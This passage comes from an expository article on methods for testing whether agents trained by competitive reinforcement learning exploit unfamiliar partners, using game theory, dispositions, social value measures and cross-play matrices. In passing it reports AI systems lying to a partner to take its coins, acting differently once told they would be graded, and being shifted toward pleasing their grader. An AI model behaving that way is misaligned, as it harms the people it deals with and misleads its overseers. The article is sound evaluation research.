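# How to test whether an agent trained by competition exploits others outside its training games

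## What competitive training teaches and what the tests must decide

Competitive training has an artificial agent play against other agents and reinforces whatever helped it win. It made programs better than the best humans at chess and Go, and researchers now use versions of it on language models. The agent learns to find and exploit its opponents' weaknesses. It may or may not do the same to partners it has never met, in tasks that nobody set up as contests. This is hard to test because the win rate and reward, which every training run already measures, can be the same in either case.

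### Policies, returns and three kinds of game

The underlying method is reinforcement learning, in which an agent observes its surroundings, acts and receives numerical rewards. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses each action based on what the agent has observed. Its return is its total reward over one episode, such as one game, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

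Once a second agent is present, the return depends on both policies. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes U_i(π_i, π_−i) for the expected return of agent i when it plays policy π_i and everyone else plays π_−i. The best response is the policy that earns the most while the others stay fixed:

BR_i(π_−i) = argmax over π_i of U_i(π_i, π_−i)

A best response is always a response to somebody. Change π_−i and yesterday's best response may be a terrible policy.

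How much there is to take from an opponent depends on the game. In a zero-sum game one side's gain is the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard small example (the row player's payoff comes first in each cell):

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Paper** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Scissors** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 60% of the time and splits the rest evenly. The best response is to always play paper, which earns an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per round. Choosing uniformly at random earns 0 on average against any opponent, but always playing paper loses every round to an opponent who switches to scissors. Profiting from an opponent's weakness is therefore different from being hard to exploit. In this literature, "exploitability" means only how much a best-responding opponent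 could win from the agent. An agent with low exploitability may take a lot or a little from others.

In a common-interest game all players share one payoff. Two people carrying a sofa into a house with two doors have this problem:

| | Left door | Right door |
|---|---|---|
| **Left door** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right door** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Nobody can gain here by making the other worse off. The whole difficulty lies in settling on the same door.

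Interests partly conflict in a mixed-motive game. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects under separate questioning each stay silent or accuse the other, and the payoffs are years in jail with a minus sign:

| | Stay silent | Accuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| **Accuse** | 0, −5 | −3, −3 |

Accusing is the best response to either choice, although both players would do better if both stayed silent. A player who accuses a silent partner shortens its own sentence by one year but lengthens the partner's by four. Most dealings outside games, such as buying, bargaining and sharing a budget, look more like this table than the other two, which is why the habits an agent brings from zero-sum training are a concern.

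### Self-play and the AlphaStar league

The simplest form of competitive training is self-play, in which an agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. It works very well in zero-sum games with no hidden information, such as chess. In other games, the agent can cycle through strategies without getting any better overall. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the company's public account of its program for the strategy video game StarCraft II, uses rock-paper-scissors to illustrate this problem. An agent that favours rock gives way to one that plays paper, then to one that plays scissors, and then to rock again, with each version beating the one before it.

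DeepMind's remedy was league training, in which agents train within a population and some exist only to find and exploit the others' weaknesses. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, also from 2019, describes the method. Every agent began as a network that imitated human replays, then learned from match results, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, plus some extra terms that kept its play close to human strategies. Twelve agents learned at once, and the system regularly froze copies of them and added these to the league as permanent opponents. After 44 days the league held almost 900 players.

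Three of the twelve were main agents, the ones DeepMind wanted to keep, with one for each of the game's playable races. A main agent spent 35% of its games on self-play and 50% against past members of the league, with harder opponents drawn more often. If x is the agent's chance of beating an opponent, that opponent's weight is (1 − x)^p. For example, with p = 2, an opponent the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats nine times in ten, and one it always beats never comes up. The remaining 15% went to past exploiters and to old opponents that the agent had forgotten how to beat.

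Three more were main exploiters, which played only against the main agents or, when losing badly, against earlier versions of those agents. Once an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reached a time limit, a frozen copy joined the league and the exploiter restarted from the original imitation network. The last six were league exploiters, which trained against the whole league to look for strategies that no member could beat.

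An exploiter got the same +1 reward for a win as a main agent, but it played different opponents. A main exploiter could earn full reward with a reckless early attack that beat the current main agent and lost to almost every other agent, because it never faced those agents in training. Vinyals and colleagues note that exploiters may find specialist strategies that are "not necessarily robust against exploitation". Adding both types of exploiter to the league still raised the main agents' test Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,824 in a simplified version of the experiment. In the full run, the main exploiters' own performance against the league declined over time.

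Main agents may be as likely as exploiters to exploit others outside the game. A main exploiter returns to its starting point after each success, so it can't build up a general skill at finding weaknesses from one target to the next. Main agents never reset, and they meet hundreds of different opponents. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) gives some reason to think that such variety teaches something general. Its agents trained against a mixed pool of fixed strategies and other learners, and they learned to work out, within a single episode, whom they were facing and how best to respond. When the experimenters removed the mixed pool or told the agents who the opponent was, play collapsed into mutual defection. The ability to read a stranger quickly is as useful for exploiting them as for cooperating with them.

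### One behaviour, two lessons

Suppose a negotiator learns to divide ten tokens with an opponent that believes whatever it hears. If the negotiator truthfully says it needs five, each side gets five. If it says it needs eight, it gets eight, so after enough rounds it says eight every time.

The agent may have learned "overclaim against this opponent", but it could equally have learned "take from whoever lets you". In training, both rules produce the same words and earn the same eight tokens, so neither the learning algorithm nor an observer who watches only the training games has data that favors one rule over the other. Several more ordinary explanations, including clumsiness, may also fit the record.

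Under the narrow rule, the negotiator has a context-bound strategy, meaning behaviour that appears only in conditions close to those in which it was learned. Under the broad rule, it has a transferable disposition, which also appears with co-players, games and tasks that differ from training. Exploiting a co-player means gaining by leaving it worse off than a stated comparison agent would have. The negotiator does this to its training opponent in both cases, leaving it two tokens where an honest negotiator would have left five. The tests must determine whether it also exploits co-players outside its training games.

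### What calling it a disposition commits one to

When we say that something has a disposition, we are making a claim about what it would do in conditions that may never have arisen. A wine glass that has sat in a cupboard for forty years is fragile even if it has never been dropped. For an agent, these conditions include interacting with partners it has never been paired with.

David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) rejects the obvious account of dispositions, the simple conditional analysis, which holds that a thing is disposed to give a certain response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent the stimulus. On this account, a tester can find out whether the negotiator is disposed to overclaim against trusting partners by giving it a trusting partner. The counterexamples to the analysis are more useful to a tester than the analysis is.

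Of the related cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), the packed glass matters most here. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material does not break when struck, but it seems wrong to conclude that it has stopped being fragile. The packing masks the disposition by blocking the process that leads from the blow to the breakage. An agent's tendency to exploit others could be masked in the same way by a partner who retaliates, a visible monitor, an instruction to be fair, or a game with nothing to take, like the sofa problem. Good behaviour in one setting therefore does not show that the tendency is absent.

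*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* paired two agents that both started with policies for extorting their co-player. Each agent's attempts at extortion pushed the other towards cooperation, and their play grew more cooperative within the episode. Someone who saw only that matchup might well have certified both as good partners. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a 2026 essay, describes a larger case in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a model on tasks that rewarded cheating. The model refused harmful requests much as the ordinary model did, until a prompt told it that it would be graded.

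The opposite error is to infer a general disposition from bad behaviour in one setting. The encyclopedia takes an example of this from Lewis. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but a man who hates styrofoam stands within earshot and tears the dish apart whenever he hears it struck. The dish breaks when struck, but the cause lies outside it. A zero-sum game can likewise be an outside cause of an agent's behaviour. Since a player there can gain only at another's expense, any competent policy will look predatory, including one that would share generously given the chance.

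Lewis was concerned with another kind of case, in which the stimulus itself creates or removes the disposition. An example is a dead wire attached to a device that makes it live the moment anyone touches it. Agents that keep learning during a test come close to this. In the extortion experiment, the agents' weights also changed across episodes, so the pairing altered their policies. A tester studying the original agent should freeze its weights and clear its memory between partners.

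Some philosophers answer the packing example by saying that the wrapped glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, rather than simply when struck. Whatever the merits of this as metaphysics, specifying the conditions is a good way to write a test report. "Overclaims against partners who accept first offers, when no third party can check" is a much better finding than "exploitative", because another laboratory can try to refute it. It also makes clear that a context-bound strategy is itself a disposition with narrow triggering conditions, and that the argument is about how wide those conditions are.

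Width comes in degrees. The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman hold that a thing has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases, and has more of the disposition than another thing if its proportion is greater. An experimenter measures something close to this proportion. The standard objection to their account, that there is no neutral way to count or weigh the cases, also applies to the experiment. Choosing twenty partners and five games means choosing the weights, even if unintentionally.

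### Why win rate and training reward leave the question open

A win rate measures how an agent performs against particular opponents. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that a policy's quality depends on the other players' strategies, so nobody can assess it in isolation. They also found that agents which learn together can overfit to one another. AlphaStar's rating put it above 99.8% of ranked human players, which is strong evidence of its skill at StarCraft against unfamiliar opponents. The rating is no evidence of how the same network would behave with an ally, because AlphaStar played without allies. A low win rate is not reassuring either, because the main exploiters succeeded in finding the main agents' weaknesses while their own standing in the league fell.

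A good score also does not show how the agent achieved it. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested language models as seeker and as hider against opponents at several levels of sophistication. Training improved play against the familiar opponent, but the gains carried over unevenly and depended on the role. Model size was also a poor predictor of performance. Against the most sophisticated of the planned opponents, a model with 3 billion parameters scored −4.9 as seeker, while a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family scored −13.0. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) ran 25 language models through 38 games and found that they played competitive games similarly, while their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Those models were not trained in a league, so the result does not show what competitive training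 does, but it does show that agents can compete in similar ways and still differ widely in how often they cooperate.

Training reward looks more promising because it shaped the agent, but it can also spread traits that it doesn't measure. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a simulation in which reward depends only on a hidden quality of each action. The experimenters gave some actions an extra trait, which the reward function ignored, and varied its correlation with quality. Under the same reward function, the trait spread during training when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. If a general readiness to take from others correlates with good bargaining, it could spread through a negotiator in the same way without anyone rewarding it. The simulation doesn't show whether the two correlate in any real agent, because the experimenters set the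 correlation by hand.

The range of situations in training may matter as much as the reward. *Physics of RL* hypothesises, from a toy mathematical model, that more varied training favours reasoning aimed at reward in general over habits that suit one task, and that enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability of such reasoning. If this also holds for exploitation, a negotiator trained against several hundred gullible opponents would be more likely to learn the broad rule than one trained against a single gullible opponent, even if both finished with the same average reward.

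## Stating the rival explanations and choosing comparison agents

The negotiator that claims eight tokens may have learned a narrow rule or a broad one. Some broad rules are harmless, so a tester needs finer distinctions. At least four explanations fit the same record of exploitative play, and their predictions differ only when the partner, the payoffs or the task changes.

### Four explanations of the same play

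A matchup trick is a move that works on one opponent and has little value elsewhere. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, produced what looks like one in the game Trust-and-Split. Two players divide ten coins in each round. Each holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values every coin at 10 points, while the other values it at 1. They exchange one message each, then submit their proposals simultaneously. The experimenters trained a small language model against a frozen larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and after about 50 training steps the small model began to gain at the larger one's expense. Sometimes it did this by insisting that scissors beat rock, which GPT-OSS-120B went along with but which would not work on an opponent that remembered the rules.

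Best-response skill is a general ability to work out which behavior earns the most against whoever is present. An agent with this skill exploits gullible partners and deals fairly with partners who would punish unfairness. The learning algorithm that found the scissors lie adapted in a similar way during training, learning to cooperate when Piche and colleagues ran it against a fixed opponent that punished greed. To show best-response skill after training, an agent with frozen weights would have to make that adjustment within a single episode.

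Under reciprocity, the agent harms only those who have harmed it. Piche and colleagues trained agents like this using Advantage Alignment, which adds a term to the usual learning signal. The term reinforces actions that help the partner when the agent has done well in recent rounds, and actions that hurt the partner when the agent has done badly. In one recorded game, the agent made a greedy proposal in round 7 that would look like exploitation to anyone who saw only that round, but the partner had been greedy before it, and the agent went back to sharing in round 9 once the partner did.

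The remaining explanation is a disposition to take from others even when taking doesn't benefit the agent or the task is shared. The agent may have come to value a partner's loss for its own sake, or it may have learned to grab whatever it can regardless of the payoffs. An agent that values its partner's loss should do more harm when it has to give up less of its own payoff to do so, while an agent that grabs out of habit should not.

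Here is what each explanation predicts in seven kinds of test:

| Test | Matchup trick | Best-response skill | Reciprocity | Disposition to take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-play with separately trained agents | Gains vanish with most new partners | Gains from weak partners, little from strong ones | Harms only partners that defect | Harms most partners, sometimes at its own cost |
| Held-out opponents with a planted weakness | Misses the new weakness | Finds it and uses it | Leaves it alone unless provoked | Tries to take, whether or not it finds the weakness |
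| Coordination benchmarks | Normal, or clumsy because of rigid habits | Good, if it can read the partner | Good | Obstructs the partner if the disposition is strong, otherwise normal |
| Cooperative and mixed-motive tasks | Close to the comparison agents | Takes when taking pays, shares when sharing pays more | Shares until the partner defects | Takes even when sharing pays more |
| One feature changed at a time | Stops when the opponent's familiar cues change | Follows the payoffs | Follows the partner's past conduct | Persists when payoffs and conduct change |
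| Behaviour outside games | No change beyond ordinary drift | Exploits where the task rewards it | Reacts only to ill-treatment | Harms others more than any comparison agent does |
| Probes and interventions on internal states | Altering the cues that identify the opponent stops the play | Altering the estimate of the partner redirects the play | Altering the record of the partner's conduct switches the harm on or off | One internal variable drives taking across unrelated tasks |

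Best-response skill and a disposition to take predict the same behaviour wherever taking benefits the agent, as it does in nearly every competitive game. A matchup trick and reciprocity both predict harmless play with a friendly stranger, so the tester has to provoke the agent to tell these two explanations apart. An agent may also fit more than one explanation. For example, a skilled best-responder may still use a few tricks it learned against old opponents.

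### Selfishness and ill will need different tests

A simple model helps to separate an agent that ignores its partner's losses from one that seeks them. Suppose the agent chooses whatever maximises

V = own payoff + w × the other's payoff

An agent with w = 0 acts only to increase its own payoff. If w is positive, it will give up some of its own payoff to help the other player, and if w is negative, it will give up some to hurt them. The weight summarizes the agent's choices, whether or not its network computes the weighted sum.

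In a zero-sum game, the opponent's payoff is the negative of the agent's own, so V = (1 − w) × own payoff, and every agent with w below 1 ranks the outcomes in the same order. An agent with w = 0.9, which cares about its opponent nearly as much as itself, should play the same chess as a spiteful one with w = −3. In a common-interest game, V = (1 + w) × own payoff, and every w above −1 gives the same ranking. An agent's play in chess can therefore show only whether w is below 1, and its play in the sofa problem can show only whether w is above −1.

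Two small choices are more informative. In each pair, the agent's own payoff comes first. If the agent chooses between (10, 10) and (11, 2), it is indifferent when 10 + 10w = 11 + 2w, which gives w = 0.125. If it chooses between (10, 10) and (9, 2), it is indifferent when 10 + 10w = 9 + 2w, which gives w = −0.125.

| Weight on the other's payoff | (10, 10) or (11, 2) | (10, 10) or (9, 2) |
|---|---|---|
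| w above 0.125 | (10, 10) | (10, 10) |
| w between −0.125 and 0.125 | (11, 2) | (10, 10) |
| w below −0.125 | (11, 2) | (9, 2) |

Choosing (11, 2) over (10, 10) could reflect either selfishness or ill will, and most bargaining tests offer only choices of this kind. Plain selfishness can often explain behaviour that looks vicious. For example, the greedy agents that Piche and colleagues trained in Trust-and-Split told their partners the truth about their hands and then proposed to take every coin, including coins worth 1 to themselves and 10 to the partner. That proposal only requires w, the weight an agent puts on its partner's payoff, to be below 0.1, and a purely selfish agent has a w of 0.

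A test of ill will must require the agent to give something up in order to do harm. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) has a clean design for this, although its subjects were people. Each participant had 40 tokens and could spend up to 20 of them to destroy another participant's tokens. Each token spent destroyed five, and the spender gained nothing. In the model, this is worth doing only if w is below −0.2. An experimenter can give an artificial agent the same task, but the agent must actually lose something by spending tokens. A language model that reads about tokens in a prompt loses nothing by spending them, unless its training has tied such numbers to reward.

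*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) let models harm a partner on the same terms, but after the partner had withheld points. The model was told that it had given its partner 50 points and received nothing back. It could then give up 6 points to remove 30 from the partner. A model that does this may only be punishing. The two designs work well together because the terms are the same. An agent that harms a partner who withheld points, but never one who did nothing wrong, is reciprocating, whereas an agent that harms both shows ill will.

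Such results are easy to misread without the innocent partner. *neuralFOMO* (2025) reports a game in which the language model Qwen-3-30B, straight after an aggressive move by its opponent, switched from a cooperative option to one that left it four points worse off and lowered the opponent's score. The paper calls the switch spite-driven, but reciprocity explains it equally well.

Another possible explanation for choosing (9, 2) over (10, 10) is that the agent wants to come first, since (9, 2) puts it ahead instead of level. This is plausible for an agent that earned +1 for every win. The tester can check by offering a choice between (20, 10) and (19, 2), which has the same threshold of w = −0.125 but leaves the agent ahead either way. An agent that only wants to be ahead has no reason to accept 19 instead of 20.

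### Social value orientation

Psychologists have measured the weight that people put on others' outcomes for decades, under the name social value orientation. The slider measure, which Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011) introduced in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, consists of six choices, each with nine possible divisions of a resource between the respondent and another person. The experimenter averages the six allocations and converts them to an angle:

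angle = arctan((mean given to other − 50) / (mean kept for self − 50))

The tangent of the angle corresponds to w. Crosetto, Weisel and Winter (2019) give the example of a respondent with an angle of 22.8° and a weight of 0.42, which is its tangent. Converting the standard cut-offs in the same way gives:

| Orientation | Angle | Tangent |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | Above 57.15° | Above 1.55 |
| Cooperative | 22.45° to 57.15° | 0.41 to 1.55 |
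| Individualist | −12.04° to 22.45° | −0.21 to 0.41 |
| Competitive | Below −12.04° | Below −0.21 |

The slider's individualist band is too wide for this purpose. An agent with w = −0.15 would choose (9, 2) over (10, 10), lowering its own payoff by 1 to reduce its partner's by 8, yet it would still fall in that band. A test report should give the angle and include the two small choices above.

Language models can take the questionnaire directly. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) calculates a probability distribution over angles instead of a single angle. The questionnaire has six questions with nine options each, so there are 531,441 possible combinations of answers. The method groups the combinations by the angle they produce and adds up the model's probabilities in each group. The distribution can show that a model is generous half the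 time and competitive the other half, which an average would hide.

It is less clear that the angle predicts how an agent plays. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) assigned angles to language-model players by describing the measure in their prompts, then had them play a resource game called Port of Mars. In trades, players with selfish angles asked for more than they offered far more often than the others did. This shows that a model can act out an orientation described in its prompt. For an agent that acquired its habits in training, the tester has to measure its angle before and after that training and check whether the change goes along with harm to partners in actual games.

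Incoherent answers can look like benign preferences. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* found that the slider had the best test-retest reliability of three measures among students, but that it classed the vast majority of random responses as cooperative or individualist. If competitive training has damaged a language model's ability to follow a questionnaire, the model may therefore get a reassuring score. Repeating the items with the options in a different order would expose the incoherence. Agents without language, such as AlphaStar, can't take the questionnaire, so the tester has to build equivalent choices into their games.

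### Co-player loss

A tester also needs a measure of harm that works in any game with scores. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) suggests one close to what is needed here. Melting Pot is a set of test games in which the agents under test meet a background population they never trained with. Its main score is the average return of the tested agents alone, so an agent that raises its own return by lowering everyone else's scores well. The paper therefore suggests also measuring the background population's average return, as an indication of how the agents might affect people.

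A fall in that return is hard to interpret without knowing what another newcomer would have done. Co-player loss adds this comparison. Let A be the tested agent, C the comparison agent and j the partner, and write U_j for the partner's average return in a given game:

co-player loss = U_j(C, j) − U_j(A, j)

A positive co-player loss means the partner did worse with the tested agent than with the comparison agent. The tested agent's gain is its own average return with that partner minus the comparison agent's. Exploitation requires a positive co-player loss and either a gain for the tested agent or evidence that it was trying for one.

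The Trust-and-Split results show how the two numbers work together. Piche and colleagues trained greedy agents on their own reward, cooperators on the sum of both players' rewards, and reciprocators with Advantage Alignment. The table shows what happened when each played with a cooperator, taking the cooperator as the comparison agent as well (points per round):

| Agent paired with a cooperator | Its own return | Cooperator's return | Co-player loss | Gain |
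|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy agent | 50.6 | 17.5 | 32.4 | 0.7 |
| Reciprocator | 44.9 | 37.1 | 12.8 | −5.0 |

The greedy agent lowered its partner's score by 32.4 points a round and raised its own by 0.7. An agent that put a weight w above about 0.02 on its partner's score would have preferred to cooperate. But this is weak evidence of ill will, because the greedy agents had trained only against copies of themselves and could not have learned what a cooperator would offer. The cooperator's score of 49.9 may also be inflated, since it comes from play with its own copy, which shares all its conventions.

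Co-player loss also depends heavily on the choice of comparison agent. A greedy partner earns 50.6 against an unconditional cooperator but only 30.0 against a reciprocator. Measured against the cooperator, the reciprocator causes a co-player loss of 20.6 and gains 8.7 for itself, simply by defending itself against defection. The unconditional cooperator is therefore the wrong baseline for partners that defect first. The tester should either use it only with partners that do not defect first or choose a baseline that also defends itself.

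### The comparison agents and what goes wrong without them

No single baseline rules out every innocent explanation, so a sound test needs three: the model from before competitive training, an otherwise identical model trained on cooperative reward, and another trained for equally long on a non-social task. It also needs several seeds of each, where a seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run.

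A tester who doesn't also test the model from before competitive training may blame that training for behavior that was already there. Piche and colleagues found that all their language models began the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards above the greedy level and gradually fell to it, which is good evidence that training changed them. In the harder games, the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to greedy play. Someone who compared only the final agents would have missed this difference.

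The starting point also limits what training can select. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tracks traits with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average level to the trait's covariance with success. A trait that never appears has no covariance with success, so selection cannot increase it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has a similar model of selection, in which patterns of thought start from implicit priors and spread to the extent that they cause behaviour that gets them selected. The rate at which the earlier model exploits partners is therefore worth recording, even if it is only one game in a thousand.

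Outsiders can make the comparison using published checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different points in training. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught checkpoints of one model different beliefs about what its grader and other authorities wanted, and found that reinforcement learning shifted the model towards pleasing the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same procedure on Olmo 3, an open model with checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not replicate, so a result about one model's training may not hold for another's.

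The cooperative twin starts from the same model and plays the same games, but its reward is the sum of both players' returns. The cooperators in Trust-and-Split are an example, because Piche and colleagues changed only the reward in the algorithm. Without this twin, the tester can't separate the effect of competitive reward from that of playing thousands of rounds of a bargaining game, which might make any model terse and too focused on numbers.

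Leibo and colleagues found that policies trained to maximise collective reward often coped less well with new social situations than policies trained on individual reward. If the cooperative twin deals badly with unfamiliar partners, they end up with little reward, and the comparison understates the loss that the competitive agent causes its co-players. The tester should check that the twin is competent with unfamiliar partners before using it for comparison.

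The non-social twin gets the same number of updates as the competitive agent, but on a task such as arithmetic puzzles or a one-player version of the game. This controls for the drift that any long training can cause. If both agents become less considerate by the same amount, competition is probably not responsible. They should also share an answer format, since Piche and colleagues observed that behaviour can depend on the format in which a model must give its actions.

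Several seeds are necessary because the same training recipe can produce different agents. Rudd-Jones, Perez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, list three sources of randomness: the agents' exploration, noise in the environment and the sampling behind each gradient update. In experiments by Piche and colleagues, two of the eight Advantage Alignment seeds produced greedy agents. If greed appears in a quarter of runs, a laboratory that trains three seeds has a 42% chance of missing it.

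Those two seeds may also explain why the reciprocators seemed to harm cooperators even when doing so lowered their own scores. If the agents from those seeds left the cooperators with 17.5 points, as the greedy agents did, then the agents from the other six must have left them with about 43.6 on average, and the co-player loss for a typical reciprocator was roughly 6 rather than 12.8. An average over seeds may not match any agent that was actually trained, so a report should list the result for each seed. Running more games per seed does not solve this problem. Piche and colleagues scored 256 games for each of eight seeds, which gives eight observations of the training method.

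An agent whose training has collapsed can look hostile. When the same team tried Advantage Alignment on another model, Olmo3 7B Instruct, all three seeds began producing malformed output after roughly 400 training steps. A partner who depends on such an agent would do badly, so the co-player loss would be high even if the agent wasn't exploiting anyone. The tester should therefore count invalid moves separately.

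### What a diverse league would favour

Some theory exists about which of the four explanations to expect from a given training set-up. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could test the *Physics of RL* hypothesis that more varied training favours reward-seeking over habits that suit one task.

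Counting the chances for reinforcement shows why this might happen. If an agent plays 10,000 training games against a single opponent, a trick that works only on that opponent has 10,000 chances to earn reinforcement. If the same games are spread evenly over 500 opponents, each such trick has 20 chances, while a strategy that works on everyone still has 10,000. The general strategy may therefore win even if it is much rarer at the start. In the toy model behind the hypothesis, the boundary between learning the general strategy and learning opponent-specific tricks is close to a straight line when starting probability and diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales. This means that each tenfold drop in the general strategy's starting probability can be offset by multiplying diversity by a roughly constant factor.

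In league training, the hypothesis counts against matchup tricks as an explanation of what the main agents learn, because these agents face hundreds of opponents. It does not help decide between a disposition to take and best-response skill. Both work against every opponent in a zero-sum league, where w has no effect on the ranking of outcomes, so training there does not select for one over the other. Which of them spreads may depend on how common each was in the starting model. A StarCraft league also varies only the opponents, while the rules and the kind of payoff stay the same, so even a strategy that works throughout the league may not carry over to a different game.

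Training in a league that included mixed-motive games should have a different effect, because taking from a partner who retaliates would reduce the agent's reward. This would select against a disposition to take from everyone, while still favouring skill at finding the best response. The resulting agent would treat partners well when they can retaliate, but might exploit those who can't.

To test whether variety in opponents spreads exploitation, the experimenter trains another set of comparison agents from the same starting model against 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 opponents, with several seeds of each. The experimenter then measures co-player loss with held-out partners who do nothing to provoke the agent. If variety spreads exploitation in the way the theory suggests it spreads reward-seeking, the loss should rise with the number of opponents. Every agent has to play the same total number of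 training games, because an agent that meets more opponents by playing more games also gets more practice.

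## Cross-play: pairing agents that were trained separately

A trick that depends on a particular matchup should fail against new opponents. The simplest way to get new opponents is to repeat the whole training run with different random seeds and swap opponents between runs. Researchers call this cross-play, and most use it to test whether agents can cooperate with unfamiliar partners. It can also show how far exploitation extends, but the results then have to be interpreted differently.

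### Building the matrix

The tester runs one training recipe n times, changing only the random seed. Each run produces a policy for each role in the game, such as buyer and seller. The tester then freezes the policies, plays the first-role policy from every run against the second-role policy from every run, and records the average return of each pairing in an n × n table. The diagonal shows the scores for policies that trained together, and the rest of the table shows the scores for policies from different runs. Papers call the diagonal scores "self-play", even when the two policies are separate networks.

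Write M(i, j) for the return when run i supplies the first player and run j the second. Then:

self-play average D = (1/n) × the sum of M(i, i) over all i

cross-play average O = (1/(n(n − 1))) × the sum of M(i, j) over all i ≠ j

proportional loss = (D − O)/D

Lanctot and colleagues introduced this loss in 2017 to measure what they called joint policy correlation. In their laser-tag game, two agents move around a small map and score a point for hitting the other twice with a beam of light. In their gathering game, the agents collect apples and can't tag each other. Each cell of the matrix was the sum of both players' points, averaged over 100 episodes.

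| Game | D | O | Loss | Loss after mixture training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, larger map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The last column comes from agents that trained against a mixture of policies instead of a single learner. On the small map, this lowered the diagonal average by about 2 points and raised the average for separately trained pairs by more than 6. Gathering showed almost no loss under either method, presumably because collecting apples requires no coordination.

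The formula fails in a zero-sum game because the players' returns always add up to zero, which makes the loss 0/0. It also gives the wrong sign when returns are negative. If partners in the prisoner's dilemma who trained together both stay silent (−1 each) and strangers both accuse (−3 each), the formula gives (−1 + 3)/(−1) = −2, which looks like a large gain. Lanctot and colleagues also describe a general version with a separate matrix for each player, which is the one to use for studying exploitation, along with the plain difference D − O in points.

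### A three-by-three example

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, use a small common-interest game that is easy to work through by hand. Both players choose one of three actions at the same time and receive the same payoff. Suppose that the agents from run A learned always to choose the first action, those from run B the second and those from run C the third. The cross-play matrix is then:

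| | Partner from A | Partner from B | Partner from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent from A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Agent from B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Agent from C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal average is D = (2 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1.67. The other six cells add up to zero, so O = 0 and the proportional loss is 100%. The agents from A and B each average −0.5 with agents from other runs, while the agent from C averages 1, so run C produces the best partner despite having the lowest score on the diagonal. No cross-play pair actually scores the average of 0, because each pair scores either −2 or 1.

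### Zero-sum games: is the advantage confined to the diagonal?

Equally strong agents split the wins in a zero-sum game, so the self-play diagonal of a cross-play matrix shows little. A more useful matrix has a column for each frozen opponent and a row for each agent trained to beat one of them. If an agent wins far more often than usual against the opponent it trained to beat, but does no better than an ordinary player against the others, it has probably learned a trick specific to that opponent.

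Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, found an extreme case with simulated humanoid robots. One robot tries to run across a line and the other tries to block it. A blocker that trained against one frozen runner never learned to stand up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the sight of it led the runner's network to choose bad movements. The experimenters then tested a runner whose view of the blocker they had replaced with a fixed, typical starting position. The blockers won these shares of games:

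| | Ordinary runner | Runner that can't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary blocker** | 47% | 78% |
| **Blocker trained against the ordinary runner** | 86% | 1% |

The specially trained blocker does better than the other blocker against one runner but is nearly useless against the other runner, so no single rating could describe its performance.

The opponents in the matrix's columns should come from separate training runs, because related opponents make a trick look more general than it is. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go program to resist an attacker, then trained an attacker to beat the improved program, and repeated this for nine rounds. The attackers could usually beat the version they had trained against and earlier versions, but the next version usually beat them when it had enough time to search. An attacker's row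 in a matrix of these results would show many wins, but all against versions of the same program.

If an agent has an advantage over every unrelated opponent in its row of the cross-play table, the advantage doesn't come from a trick that works only against a particular opponent. It could still come from either skill or ill will, which look alike in zero-sum play.

### Common-interest games: private conventions

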